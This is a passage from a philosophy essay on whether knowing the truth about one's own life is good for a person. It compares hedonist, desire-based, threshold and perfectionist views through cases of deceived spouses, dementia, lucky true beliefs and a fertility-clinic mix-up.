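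The result also depends on what we stipulate she enjoys. A woman who would not mind an affair may never have taken much pleasure in fidelity itself. If she enjoys her husband's company, then she enjoys something real and the theory makes no correction. Other pleasures are harder to classify. Mathison gives the example of someone who enjoys playing the piano only because he believes he could have been a professional. He really is playing, but his enjoyment depends on a belief that may be false. It is also unclear how large the corrections should be. A man who believes he came nineteenth in a race when he came twentieth should surely lose much less than the businessman, if he loses anything.

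By the usual definition, the theory is no longer hedonistic, because two people can have exactly the same pleasures for the same length of time and still be unequally well off if one of them is mistaken. Only the truth can explain that difference. Pleasure or pain is still necessary for a life to have any value or disvalue, however much truth it contains. But one could adjust pleasures in the same way for beauty or moral desert, and the result would be very like an objective list whose items people must enjoy. The theory also leaves the value of truth as unexplained as it is on Parfit's list, since nothing in the nature of pleasure explains why a true object should make a pleasure worth more.

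Truth-adjusted hedonism can explain why it is better to be happy about something real, but it is even less help in explaining why it might be good to know something sad. Feldman considers a businessman deeply pained by the false belief that his wife doesn't love him, and admits that he has no clear intuition about whether the falsehood makes the pain worse, better or neither. Mathison thinks it makes no difference, because pains are just as bad inside an experience machine as outside it. Either way, the theory implies that a wife who learns of an affair and is miserable gains nothing from being right.

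### Someone who does not want to know

Desire theorists don't need to ask how anyone would react to the truth. On Parfit's Success Theory, the deception is bad for Nina simply because she wants not to be deceived. It may well be bad for Ruth too, because people can want something and still take its loss calmly.

But wanting not to be deceived is different from wanting to know. Hooker's sleuth died wrongly believing that she had solved her case. If she wanted only that nobody should lie to her, her mistake did not frustrate that desire. Suppose that Clare wants her husband to be faithful and also wants never to find out if he isn't. If he has an affair, the Success Theory implies that it is bad for her, but telling her about it would frustrate her second desire as well.

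Petersen suspects that the businessman case is persuasive partly because we don't know whether he was like Clare. If he had preferred not to hear certain things, to protect his pleasant experiences, Petersen guesses that more people would be reluctant to deny that he was doing well. Perhaps they would, but not wanting to know the truth is very different from not minding it. Clare avoids the truth because it would crush her, so on Sumner's theory her happiness counts for as little as Nina's. On the Success Theory she is better off not being told.

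Many desire theorists would consider what Clare would want if she knew the relevant facts, rather than what she actually wants. The difficulty here is that these facts include whether her husband is faithful, so an informed Clare would already know what the actual Clare wants not to know. One solution, which Hawkins takes from Peter Railton, is to ask what the informed Clare would want for the actual Clare. But an informed Clare who understood exactly how it feels to know might well want the actual Clare not to be told. The facts she considers also cannot include that knowledge is good for her, because on the Success Theory, whether it is good for her depends on what she would prefer.

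Parfit's favoured version of the theory does somewhat better. It counts only global preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or some part of it considered as a whole. He imagines a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful but leaves a person with an overwhelming desire for another dose every morning, which she can always satisfy. Adding up all her satisfied desires would imply that the addiction benefited her. Parfit thinks we should instead ask whether she would prefer to live as an addict. A wife who wants reassurance every evening, and always gets it in the form of a lie, is in a rather similar position. Her satisfied wishes count for nothing if, considering her marriage as a whole, she would prefer not to live with an illusion. This still doesn't help with Clare if, on reflection, she prefers ignorance.

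Hawkins therefore tries to show that people like Clare do want to know. She argues that caring about something involves wanting to see it, appreciate it or know that it exists. It also involves caring what happens to it, which makes a person want to know how it is doing. Somebody with no interest in the facts about her marriage probably doesn't care about her marriage. If this is right, nearly everyone wants to know about the things that matter most to them, though the desire may be only an unconscious disposition. A desire theorist could then say that such knowledge is normally good for people in itself, without putting it on a list of goods.

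The argument is appealing, and it explains why a person's own marriage matters more than the neighbours'. But a lack of interest can be good evidence of not caring even if some people do care and don't want to know. A woman who gave up a baby for adoption may ask never to hear about the child, because any news would make it unbearable to stay away. She seems to care a great deal. Hawkins can reply that the mother does want to know but a stronger desire stops her from asking, since people don't usually need to protect themselves from news that doesn't interest them. But if asking questions and refusing to ask them both show a desire to know, the theory risks being confirmed by any behaviour, and it is hard to say what lacking the desire would look like.

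One way to test the reply is to imagine that someone offers to tell the mother about her child only if the news is good, and otherwise to let her believe that it is good. If she would happily accept, she wants reassurance. If she would find the offer useless because she would never know whether to believe the good news, she wants the truth. People probably differ on this. Many still want the truth when it can no longer help anyone, like Asta, a mother in an example of Sumner's who wants to know how her son died in a war, whatever the answer is. This suggests that the desire for truth isn't always a means to something else, but it doesn't show that everyone who cares has it.

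Hawkins also admits that the desire to know will often conflict with another desire. Someone who has devoted years to a project wants to know how it turned out, but if she suspects that it failed, she may also actively want not to know. On a desire theory, both knowing and not knowing would then be good for her. If the first desire has a strength of 6 and the second a strength of 9, finding out makes her worse off by 3, leaving aside how the news makes her feel. Hawkins doesn't regard this as a defect. She thinks it too simple to treat knowledge of one's life as wholly good, and the theory still gives that knowledge a presumptive value.

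She may be conceding more than she has to. People who don't want to know something usually want to avoid the pain of knowing it, and wouldn't object to the knowledge if it didn't hurt. Desire theorists commonly count only what a person wants for its own sake, since otherwise they would count the same benefit twice. If the woman with the failed project wants ignorance only to avoid pain, then ignorance isn't good in itself for her, and only the pain counts against the value of knowing. Likewise, if she wants to know about the project only so that she can rescue it, knowing is merely useful to her.

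Hawkins's proposal gives no value to knowing facts that a person has stopped caring about. Suppose a man walked out on his daughter thirty years ago and now never thinks of her. He has no desire, conscious or unconscious, to know how she is, so on this view he loses nothing by not knowing whether she is a judge, in prison or dead. Anyone who thinks he is missing an important truth about his own life has to say that some facts belong in an accurate picture of it whether he cares about them or not.

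## Which truths about a life matter, and how many?

The man who walked out on his daughter has also forgotten thousands of other things about his life, and nearly all of them are no loss to him. In *Knowing well-being*, a draft conference talk, the philosopher Eric Wiland says he would be no better off knowing who first scored 500,000 points in the video game Tetris, or even the date he himself first scored 50,000, though that is a fact about his own life. So anyone who thinks knowing about one's life is good in itself has to say which facts count and how many of them a person needs.

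### What belongs in the picture

Hawkins begins with the big things a person has done or that have happened to her, the ones that pushed her life in a particular direction. If she acted for a conscious reason, she needs to know that reason too. Hawkins's example is going to graduate school in philosophy. She would be missing an important part of her life if she forgot that she went, and she would also be missing something if she remembered going but almost nothing else from those years. So a person also needs many lesser memories, to give her a sense of the texture of her life and to connect one period with another.

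It doesn't much matter which of the lesser events a person remembers. Hawkins can't say what she did on most days of any given year, and doubts that she would be significantly better off if she could. Two sisters might remember quite different afternoons from the same childhood and understand it equally well.

A person also has to know about the people in her life, and she has to know more about those who play a larger part in it. If she wants a loving relationship with her sister, her desire is fulfilled as long as they have one. To know her own life, she should know that they have one and also have a roughly correct sense of how it has gone, what each of them has wanted from it, how her actions have affected her sister and how her sister feels about her. The man who left his daughter lacks at least some of this knowledge, since he has no idea how his leaving affected her.

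Finally, she needs to know how her projects turned out and why. Hawkins adds that this usually requires some knowledge of the society and period she lives in. If a shopkeeper blames her shop's failure on her own poor judgment, when it failed because the town's main employer had closed, she has misunderstood a large part of her working life.

Hawkins admits that all this can seem "maddeningly imprecise", and says that one could add categories or refine these. It is also unclear what makes a fact significant. One standard is how much it shaped the rest of the person's life, which resembles Hurka's idea that a truth is worth more if it explains many others. Another is how much it matters to her. A fact can meet one standard without meeting the other. A woman may owe her whole career to a clerk who mislaid a stronger candidate's application, but she doesn't seem to miss much if she never hears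 of it. Her father's last words may have changed nothing she did afterwards, yet she would be sorry to have them wrong. Hawkins's categories include facts of both kinds, which is probably sensible, but it means that the categories don't follow from a single principle.

### A rich picture with one large mistake

In its simplest form, the knowledge claim implies that more knowledge is always better, so even knowing the date of a Tetris score would make a person slightly better off. Hawkins therefore revises the claim to say that it is good in itself to understand one's life correctly as a whole, with none of the main categories missing and a good deal of detail filled in. This sets a fairly high threshold, and once a person has reached it, learning more about her life makes her neither better nor worse off. The revision also lets Hawkins treat mild self-flattery as harmless in many cases.

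Suppose Nora remembers her childhood well, understands why her career stalled and knows her children better than most parents do. Her one mistake is believing that her husband loves her. He stopped years ago and stays because he likes the house. If the threshold were just a number of true beliefs, Nora would easily meet it, and the revised claim would imply that she loses nothing by being deceived. That would be a problem, because deceived spouses are among the examples that made the knowledge claim attractive.

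Hawkins can avoid it. A person doesn't need to know everything that others feel about her, but Hawkins counts being "completely off-base" about someone important as a failure to know the significant facts of one's life. So Nora is below the threshold. She also wrongly thinks that her husband sat by her hospital bed because he was afraid of losing her, and that he turned down a job abroad for her sake. The verdict would be less clear if he had fallen out of love only last month and had behaved the same since, because Nora would still have a roughly correct sense of how her marriage had gone, which is what Hawkins asks for.

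Hawkins says that knowledge above the threshold adds nothing, but doesn't say how the value changes below it, so it is unclear how much Nora loses by falling short. If having the picture is all or nothing, she loses everything that knowledge of her life could give her. Two implausible results follow. Nora is as badly off in that respect as Polly, who has spent her whole life in an experience machine and is wrong about nearly everything, and she would be no worse off in that respect if her children were deceiving her too.

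The threshold could instead be a ceiling, so that each significant truth adds something until the picture is good enough, and further truths add nothing. But this requires a measure of how much each truth adds, so it already includes most of a rival view, on which every fact counts in proportion to its importance. To compare the views, suppose that understanding her marriage is worth 30 to Nora, understanding her children 20, understanding her work 20 and remembering the rest of her past 30. Suppose also that the threshold is 90 and that reaching it is worth 90.

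| | Facts weighted by importance | Threshold, all or nothing | Threshold as a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows all of it | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Someone who has forgotten some lesser events | 92 | 90 | 90 |
| Nora | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Nora, if her children deceive her too | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Polly | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted view and the ceiling agree about everyone with a serious gap in her knowledge. They differ only about people who know a great deal, and in those cases the weighted view has trouble with small facts. If each remembered afternoon has even a slight fixed weight, then enough of them could make up for Nora's mistake about her husband. If each has no weight, then all of them together have none, and it would be no loss to remember graduate school only as a line on one's CV. So the value of a lesser memory seems to depend on how many others a person already has. Hawkins's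 view explains this well, and because it requires every main category, remembering many afternoons can't make up for being wrong about one's marriage.

The threshold works less well for large facts. A woman of seventy with an unusually full and accurate picture of her life might learn that the anonymous donor who paid for her training was her late father, whom she had always thought indifferent to her. If knowing something about one's life is ever good in itself, it should be good here. Hawkins would have to say either that the news adds nothing or that the woman had been below the threshold all along. The second answer is better, but if any important gap puts a person below the threshold, reaching it just means knowing all the important facts. It seems more accurate to weight large facts by their importance and keep the threshold for the many small ones, where what matters is knowing enough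 of them.

### A mother who has forgotten her children

Memory loss can also take away a person's knowledge of large facts about her life, without anyone lying to her. Hawkins imagines developing dementia late in life and forgetting her children. She thinks this would make her life worse, even if she didn't realise she had forgotten them and so felt no regret, because she would be cut off from the reality of her own life.

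Forgetting one's children usually brings other harms besides the loss of knowledge. A mother who no longer knows her son can't look forward to his visits or ask him about his work. To isolate the loss of knowledge, we could imagine that she enjoys his visits as much as ever but takes him for a kind stranger. Many people will still think she has lost something. They may partly be feeling sorry for the son, since it is painful to be a stranger to one's own mother. Their relationship has also changed, so the case doesn't isolate knowledge completely.

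Memory loss gives another reason to reject the all-or-nothing threshold. By the time a person forgets her children, she has probably forgotten much of her working life and her marriage, and would already be below any high threshold. Forgetting her children would then make her no worse off, although it seems the worst loss of all.

Philosophers who write about dementia mostly discuss whether a patient's former values still bear on what is good for her, and less often whether knowledge is good for her in itself, but their views have consequences for the forgetful mother. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) describes a "presentist" position, which he illustrates with the views of the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser. Dresser holds that a patient's interests depend on her present capacities, and that it makes no sense to say privacy or dignity affects the well-being of many severely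 impaired people. If the mother can no longer care whether she knows her children, it seems to follow that not knowing them isn't bad for her.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that when someone has lost her sense of her life as a whole, we should look to the convictions she had before. On this view, a woman who built her life around her children would have lost something central to it by forgetting them. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska agrees that former values can matter, but only once a person can no longer value anything or, in her later work, can no longer care about anything. Until then, what is good for the patient depends on her present outlook. So if the mother still cares about the garden and the other residents, her old devotion to her children doesn't affect what is good for her now. If she declines further and stops caring about anything, it counts again. It is strange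 that forgetting her children should start to be bad for her only when she becomes more ill. Franklin-Hall raises a more general form of this worry, asking why former values should start to count just when a person loses an ability, if they don't normally count.

Franklin-Hall proposes that a former value continues to count unless the person has revised it, and that she can revise it only while she can still understand what she used to value and why. He describes a Ms. Bell, who happily gives away heirlooms that she once cared a lot about keeping in the family. If she can no longer reconsider that old wish, it still counts as her last real verdict on the subject, alongside the pleasure she now takes in giving. The forgetful mother hasn't decided that her children are unimportant, so on this view her ignorance of them can still be bad for her. The man who walked out on his daughter, by contrast,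 could reconsider and has simply stopped caring. The proposal explains why many people would feel that the mother has lost something and be less sure about the man. But it makes the loss depend on what she once valued, so it doesn't support the knowledge claim in its pure form.

Hawkins can't use this explanation, because *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* (2014) denies that past desires and values are ever relevant to what is good for someone now. The paper is about Rupina, who asked in an advance directive not to be treated for any potentially fatal condition if she developed Alzheimer's disease. She now has the disease and is happy most of the time, cares about many things and is afraid of dying. Dworkin and the philosopher Jeff McMahan argue that letting her die would be best for her. Hawkins thinks that if she catches pneumonia, antibiotics would be best for her, whatever respect for her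 directive may require. Hawkins limits this conclusion to patients like Rupina, because many people with Alzheimer's are frightened or anxious.

This is compatible with saying that Rupina would be missing something if she forgot her children, since her life could lack one good and still be well worth living. But it limits how Hawkins can explain the loss. One possible explanation is that a life in which a mother ends up not knowing her children is sadder as a whole. But Hawkins argues in the Rupina paper that judgments about a whole life don't track what is good for the person, and the judgment that Rupina would be missing something may well be of that kind. Another possible explanation is Hawkins's suggestion that caring about something involves wanting to know about it. That may explain the loss for a woman who searches the ward every evening for someone she can't name, but not for one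 who is entirely serene, unless we say that she still cares about people she doesn't know exist. So explaining the loss for a woman who feels no regret seems to require an objective-list theory, which Hawkins is reluctant to adopt.

One could also dispute how much the mother has lost. *The Person as Environmentally Integrated* (Carter, 2024) approaches dementia through extended cognition, the idea that things outside a person's head can be part of her thinking. It opens with Christine Bryden's question of how the slow deterioration of her brain could by itself mean that she was disintegrating as a human being. If a notebook can hold part of someone's memory, perhaps a wall of labelled photographs can hold part of the mother's, provided that she relies on it as she once relied on her own memory. The photographs would help her if she recognised her family in them, but much less if she read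 the names and they meant nothing to her.

### Knowing that you are doing well

Hawkins's categories don't include how well one's life is going overall. Wiland thinks that nobody's life can go perfectly without this knowledge. His thesis is that you are doing well if and only if you know that you are. It is trivial that if you know you are doing well, then you are, because nobody can know something false. The controversial claim is that everyone who is doing well knows it.

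Wiland restricts this thesis to people who are *fully* well off, since it would be hard to believe about ordinary good lives. He accepts that someone with unrealistic expectations, or little interest in reflection, can have a decent life without knowing that she does. He compares being fully well off to a glass being full, because one glass can be fuller than another although neither is full. He adds that a doctor can sensibly tell a patient she is perfectly healthy without meaning that she has the powers of a cheetah. The restriction makes the thesis more plausible but less informative. People who think that one more friend or pleasure could improve any life will say that nobody is fully well off, and on their view the thesis is true only because it applies to nobody.

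Wiland's main example is Ivan, who has a loving family, achieves his goals and has time for play and reflection. Ivan knows he has these things and correctly believes they are good for him, yet he senses that something isn't right. Wiland concludes that if Ivan thinks he isn't doing well, then he isn't, and that if he is undecided, he could be doing better.

Wiland expects this to appeal to subjectivists. Many of them hold that nothing can be good for a person unless it connects with what she cares about, and he suggests that the same should hold for her life as a whole. Alwood argues in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being* that every theory must allow that people can be alienated from their own well-being. If he is right, this support for Wiland's view is weaker. Ivan's unease is also unpleasant, so a hedonist can agree that he falls short of a perfect life without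 giving knowledge any value.

Wiland worries that the thesis is circular. If someone is well off partly because she knows that she is well off, it is unclear what exactly she knows. He leaves this problem open and doesn't claim that the knowledge is an additional prudential good. Suppose that Maya has everything else a perfect life requires. If she believes on good grounds that she is fully well off, she is. If she believes that she isn't, she is also right. Since which of these is true depends on her own belief, it is hard to see what good grounds she could have had for it beforehand.

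Both answers are at least consistent. *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism* describes a worse problem for theories on which a person's judgments about what is good for him determine his welfare. Pythagoras has had nine such judgments satisfied, and his tenth is, roughly, that it is good for him to have fewer than ten satisfied. If the tenth is satisfied, the total is ten, so the tenth is not satisfied. If it is not satisfied, the total is nine, so it is satisfied. Wiland's thesis doesn't produce a contradiction like this, though it makes Maya's welfare oddly dependent on her own opinion of her welfare.

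No work called *Knowing well-being* appears in Wiland's own list of publications or in the selection on his page at the University of Missouri–St. Louis. He did publish *The Circularity of Welfare Judgements* (2025) in the *Journal of Ethics*, and its keywords include alienation and subjectivism.

Wiland also considers people who are content and have no view about how well they are doing. Ivan's case doesn't show that they are missing anything, since they have no doubts. Wiland replies that such people must be extremely rare. He knows that Los Angeles is not in Delaware even though he seldom thinks about it, and a contented person could know in the same way that she is doing well. The draft breaks off soon afterwards with a request for help with the section.

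The reply is reasonable if a contented gardener only has to know whether she is doing all right, which most people could say of themselves at once. But Wiland restricted his thesis to the fully well off, so it requires her to know that her life is going as well as it could. She may never have formed an opinion about that, even tacitly, and it isn't obvious that forming one would improve her life.

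Other people have thought about the question and concluded that nothing is ever good or bad for anyone. Kelley (2021), in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism*, maintains that these people can still be benefited and harmed. Wiland can agree, because his thesis concerns only the highest level of well-being. But he has to say that a person who accepted this mistaken theory could never reach that level, however well the rest of her life went.

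## Must you know, and is a false belief worse than none?

A person can be right about an important part of her life without knowing it. Suppose that Helen's husband loves her but is so reserved that she has almost no evidence of it. She believes that he loves her because she can't bear to think otherwise, and she would believe it just as firmly if he didn't. Her belief is true, but only by luck. Suppose instead that she finds a tender letter in his handwriting and assumes that he wrote it for her, but he wrote it to someone else, years before they met. She now has a justified true belief, because the letter is good evidence, but she is still right partly by luck. If he had written the letter to Helen because he loved her, she would know that he does.

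Hawkins distinguishes two ways philosophers use "justified". A belief may be reasonable given the person's evidence, or it may come from a generally reliable process, such as good eyesight. Neither is enough for knowledge. Someone who looks at a stopped clock may have good reason to think it is four o'clock. If it happens to be four, she is right, but she doesn't know the time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* traces the question of why knowledge should be worth more than true belief to Plato's *Meno*. In Plato's example, a traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there as surely as one who knows the way. Helen's wishful belief is also true, so the question is whether it is as good for her as knowledge would be.

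### Julia's luck

Hawkins thinks a true belief is enough, even if it falls short of knowledge, and first argues that it can be just as useful. A talented baseball player in a remote town has one chance to play in front of scouts. His coach writes down the wrong date, but the player loses the note, misremembers what it said, and by a fluke arrives at the right date. He turns up, plays and gets recruited. Knowing the date would have served him no better. He can't expect to be so lucky again, so he has a strong practical reason to want reliable ways of forming beliefs. But reliability is useful because it produces many true beliefs over time, and it doesn't make any single true belief more useful.

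To test whether freedom from luck is good in itself, Hawkins describes Julia, who had a rich and interesting life and true beliefs about all its significant facts. She believed that she had been married to Charles for years, that they had both enjoyed their travels in Africa the most, and that he loved her and appreciated her best features. Every one of these beliefs was true by fluke, which Hawkins admits would take some bizarre science fiction. While Julia was alive, anyone who cared about her would have wanted her to have a more reliable grip on the truth, because nobody can count on such luck. But her beliefs stayed true, and Hawkins doesn't see how depending on luck made her life any worse.

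Hawkins supports this with a comparison. Rebecca and George are well suited and would be happy together. In one story, they have known each other for years, and nobody is surprised when they marry. In the other, Rebecca refuses to meet George because her parents recommended him. They marry only because she runs into him in a park a few weeks before she is due to leave the country for eight years. The marriage is equally good for her in both stories.

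The comparison works for marriage, but luck matters to some other goods. Hurka describes an archer who aims well. A gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and an equally strong gust blows it back, so that it hits the target. Few people would call the hit an achievement. We can't tell from Rebecca's story whether being right about one's life is like a happy marriage, in which case Julia lacked nothing, or like archery, in which case she lacked a great deal.

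Julia's case is also harder to judge than Hawkins suggests. When Charles was worried, Julia believed that he was, but not because he looked worried or told her so. Nothing about him ever explained her beliefs about him. That sounds less like a marriage than like two separate lives that happen to fit together, and a reader who senses that something is missing may be responding to this.

A smaller case avoids the problem. Two widows both rightly believe that their husbands loved them. One believes it because of how he treated her for forty years, the other because she wants to. They are equally confident, and nobody will ever challenge their beliefs. The first widow may have something that the second lacks, but this difference seems small compared with the difference between either of them and a widow who wrongly believes that her husband loved her.

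Hawkins expects many readers to resist the conclusion that a true belief is as good as a justified one, and admits having struggled with it too.

### Being in touch with the facts

Nozick suggested in *The Examined Life* that people want to track reality. On the usual understanding, a person tracks a fact if she would have believed something else had the fact been different. Hawkins replies that even Julia tracked reality in a sense, since her beliefs kept adjusting as the world changed. This sense is very weak, because nothing in the story ensures that she would have noticed if Charles had stopped loving her. A better reply for Hawkins would be that Charles never did stop loving her, and it is unclear why something that never happened should have made her actual life worse.

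Hurka instead requires an actual connection, in which the fact helps to explain the person's evidence. He discusses a demon who wants someone to believe that it is 20 degrees and would have made the thermometer read 20 whatever the temperature. Because it is in fact 20 degrees, the demon does nothing, and the person who reads the thermometer knows the temperature. Similarly, a husband might have faked devotion perfectly if he had fallen out of love, but never had to. His wife would have been fooled, so she doesn't track his love in Nozick's sense, yet his love explains everything she has seen. It is hard to believe that she is missing anything, which favours Hurka's condition over Nozick's.

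Another of Hurka's cases shows what the connection might add. A man has one ticket in a lottery of a thousand, and the draw took place yesterday. He correctly believes that he lost, but he doesn't know it, because his evidence is purely statistical and has no connection with the draw. Suppose a wife believed that her husband was faithful only because a survey had found that 999 in a thousand husbands like him were. Even if she was right, many people would find this a strange way to be sure of her husband, and they might well feel that she was out of touch with him.

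For facts about relationships, however, requiring the fact to explain the belief can be too strict. In another of Hurka's cases, a thermometer gives random readings and an angel quickly changes the temperature to match. The person who reads it is always right but doesn't know the temperature, because the reading explains the temperature and not the other way round. Similarly, if a husband stays faithful because his wife trusts him, her trust at first explains his fidelity, so she doesn't yet know that he is faithful. But she hardly seems worse off for that.

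Hurka leaves open whether the connection adds a lot of value or only a little, so he and Hawkins may not be far apart about Helen's letter. They disagree more about her wishful thinking. Hurka tends to think that justification without truth is worth more than truth without justification, when the subject is equally significant. He thinks a scientist who examines the evidence carefully and arrives at a false theory has "done better cognitively" than one who has no evidence and hits on the truth by fluke. By the same reasoning, a man who judges his marriage sensibly from evidence that his wife has faked would have more of what is valuable than Helen, who guesses right.

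The careful scientist deserves more credit, but a person can deserve credit for something that does her no good. The businessman's friends would hardly console him by pointing out how well he had reasoned. Hurka is also willing to speak of what is simply good, whereas the question here is what is good for the believer. So someone can accept his verdict on the scientists and still think that Helen is better off than the deceived husband, at least with respect to the truth about their marriages.

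### Missing a good and having something bad

Being wrong about one's own life might only deprive a person of the good of being right, or it might also be bad in itself. Mathison illustrates the difference with a man who is on his way to buy an ice cream when he gets such terrible back pain that he can't reach the stand. Missing the pleasure of the ice cream adds nothing to his well-being, but the pain is bad in itself and so lowers it.

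In *An Introduction to Ill-Being* (2014), Kagan asks what the opposite of knowledge is, if knowledge is good for people. False belief is a more natural candidate than ignorance, because everyone is ignorant of countless facts about her own life, such as what she ate on most Tuesdays, and if each gap made her life worse, every life would be dreadful. But a belief can also go against the evidence, which is different from merely lacking support. Using such distinctions, Mathison counts eleven states that fall short of justified true belief.

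According to Kauppinen, Kagan holds that false beliefs are bad for people and that unjustified false beliefs are worse. In the passage Mathison quotes, Kagan firmly commits only to the claim that the worst state, a false belief in the face of contrary evidence, "is indeed bad for you".

Hurka has defended two different views. In 2010, as Mathison reports, he held that being wrong about one's own situation is a positive evil, and that this evil is greater than the good of being right, which is small at most. He didn't think it was bad for Aristotle to be wrong about physics, partly because Aristotle's beliefs may have been justified. But people in an experience machine may also be justified in their beliefs, so the difference between them and Aristotle must be that their mistakes are about themselves.

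If this earlier view is right, the truth about one's life matters mainly because it keeps one from being wrong. But according to Kauppinen, Hurka held in *The Parallel Goods of Knowledge and Achievement* (2020) that a false belief is no worse than no belief on the subject. On this view, only an unjustified false belief is bad in itself, because the believer has violated the norms of reason.

One way to choose between these views is to compare two people in tanks who feel equally good all their lives. One has false beliefs about a career and a family. The other is absorbed in music and has no beliefs about where she is or what she has done. Anyone who thinks false belief is worse than none should think the first person is worse off. But that isn't obvious, and some people will pity the second person more because so little goes on in her mind. This supports Hurka's later view only weakly, because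 the two lives also differ in other ways.

### Kauppinen's ranking

Since Kauppinen thinks that people do well by reasoning competently and understanding a fundamental subject, he ranks failures by how far they fall short of that aim. From the least bad to the worst, they are:

1. reasoning well about a shallow subject and understanding it;
2. reasoning badly about a fundamental subject but understanding it by luck;
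3. reasoning badly about a shallow subject but understanding it by luck;
4. reasoning well about a fundamental subject and failing to understand it;
5. reasoning well about a shallow subject and failing to understand it;
6. reasoning badly about a fundamental subject and failing to understand it;
7. reasoning badly about a shallow subject and failing to understand it.

Kauppinen's example of the worst failure is someone who tries and fails to work out whether the actor Michael Douglas was born before or after his father. Only the last two failures are bad in themselves. To draw the line in the parallel case of action, Kauppinen asks whether, consequences aside, the person would have been better off never having tried.

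Although Kauppinen requires competence for full success, he ranks lucky understanding above careful failure, and so disagrees with Hurka about luck. He argues that understanding a subject involves being able to reason about it, however one came to understand it. He compares a physicist whose good instruments produce plausible but random results with someone who watches children play soccer and, by coincidence, comes to understand chess. He thinks an outsider should feel more sympathy for the physicist, which suggests that she is worse off. But people also feel more sympathy for someone who did everything right and failed, because the failure seems unfair. Sympathy is therefore not a very reliable guide to how badly off someone is.

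Kauppinen thinks a wrong answer is worse for a person than no answer, because it is further from what reason aims at. But on his theory, an isolated false belief isn't bad in itself unless it contributes to misunderstanding or a lack of understanding. Someone who has never thought about a question hasn't failed at all, though she may be missing something good.

### One affair in five states of mind

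Suppose that Helen's husband is having an affair. She might know because she has read his messages. She might believe it out of groundless jealousy and happen to be right. She might have no view. She might reasonably believe that he is faithful, because he hides the affair well. Or she might believe that he is faithful despite the hotel receipts in his coat, because she wants it to be true. We have to imagine that she feels the same in all five cases.

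Hawkins doesn't say whether a false belief is worse than none, so the table treats both as merely lacking the good of being right. Hurka's column follows his more recent view.

| Helen's state of mind | Hawkins | Kagan | Hurka | Mathison | Kauppinen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows of the affair | Good | Good | Best | Best | Good if she understands her marriage |
| Believes it by luck | As good as knowing | Better than a reasonable false belief | Some value | Usually below a reasonable false belief | Good if she understands her marriage |
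| Has no view | Lacks the good | Lacks the good | Lacks the good | Not ranked | Lacks the good |
| Reasonably believes he is faithful | Lacks the good | Bad | More value than a lucky truth | Usually above a lucky truth | At worst lacks the good |
| Wishfully believes he is faithful | Lacks the good | Worse | Bad | Worst | Bad if she has reasoned about it |

Everyone except Hawkins singles out the wishful false belief as especially bad. Mathison explains that it is bad to go so strongly against reason, which implies that Helen is worse off the more evidence she ignores. The odd result is that if her husband leaves another receipt in his coat and she explains it away, she is worse off, although she believes exactly what she did before. It seems more natural to say that she is now more open to criticism. A perfectionist like Kauppinen can insist that using her reason badly is a way of doing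 badly, but someone who doesn't already accept perfectionism has little reason to agree. So the agreement in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from philosophers who already value the good use of reason.

They disagree about the value of a belief that is true only by luck. Mathison considers a doctor who must choose between a treatment that will work and one that the evidence favours. He thinks the doctor's own life usually goes better if he believes what the evidence supports, although for the patient's sake we might hope he has the true belief, even without good grounds. The philosopher Kieran Setiya has proposed that, other things being equal, it is better for a person if the available evidence points toward the truth. Mathison agrees only that such evidence is useful, since misleading evidence leads to bad decisions.

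In Helen's case, though, Setiya's principle seems to capture something more. If her husband hides the affair well, her careful reasoning leads her further from the facts of her marriage. She has reasoned as well as anyone could, but she wanted to find out whether he was faithful, and she is wrong about that. This gives some support to Hawkins and Kagan, who rank a true belief reached by luck above her reasonable mistake.

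Most wives trust their husbands without thinking about it, so Helen would normally have to start doubting hers to have no view about whether he is faithful. Suppose a friend suspects the affair and can't prove it but could make Helen unsure. If false belief is bad in itself, the friend would remove something bad from Helen's life even if she never learned anything more. If it isn't, the doubt seems to benefit her only if it leads her to the truth.

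A confident mistake about something central usually does more damage than a gap. Helen wrongly believes her husband is faithful, so she also misreads his late nights and sudden generosity, and she is grateful to him for things he did out of guilt. If she had no view about his fidelity, she would at least not have based these further mistakes on a false one. We can explain the damage without counting each false belief as a separate evil, since her mistake about the affair prevents her from being right about much else.

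The answer affects how much worse off telling Helen about the affair would leave her. On the earlier numbers for the four marriages, she would be 6 worse off if hidden facts don't harm her, but only 3 worse off if her false belief already counted as −3.

### Lied to or merely mistaken

The affair is a poor test of whether deception is worse for the victim than an honest mistake, because a husband can hardly hide an affair from his wife by accident. A better test involves two fathers, Peter and Luke. Each has a daughter conceived at a fertility clinic that mixed up its samples, so neither man is the biological father. Both believe they are, on equally good evidence, and both die without learning otherwise. Nobody ever discovers the mistake in Luke's case, but Peter's wife finds out when their daughter is three and hides it from him for the rest of his life.

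The two men were equally wrong about their daughters, but Peter was also wrong to think his wife would have told him something so important. The knowledge claim implies that this further mistake made him somewhat worse off than Luke. If Luke was also honestly mistaken about something else equally important, the claim gives us no reason to think Peter was worse off.

Mathison makes a similar argument about autonomy. An addict and a victim of psychological manipulation both lose control of their lives. Mathison thinks the loss itself is equally bad for both, though the manipulated person was also wronged. He would find it strange if how someone lost a good, and not just the loss, affected how well off they are. If the same is true of knowledge, Peter's wife wronged him by deceiving him, but the deception didn't make his ignorance about his daughter any worse for him than Luke's was for Luke.

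Many people will think this leaves something out. Parfit included deception in his sample list of things that are bad for people, and on the Success Theory Peter is worse off if he wanted not to be deceived. In *Death*, Nagel also thought that a betrayal can be a misfortune even for someone who never finds out. *How can beliefs wrong* (2020) describes such misfortunes as relational harms.

Suppose instead that Peter's wife never knew, and that a clerk at the clinic, whom he never met, found the error and destroyed the file. In Luke's case, a flood destroyed the file. The clerk wronged Peter, but it is hard to believe that Peter's life went worse than Luke's because a clerk rather than a flood kept the truth from him. When Peter's wife hid the truth, her silence also made their marriage less honest, and honesty is part of what makes a marriage good. This suggests that a lie can be worse for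 its victim than an equally serious mistake, mostly because it damages his relationship with the liar.

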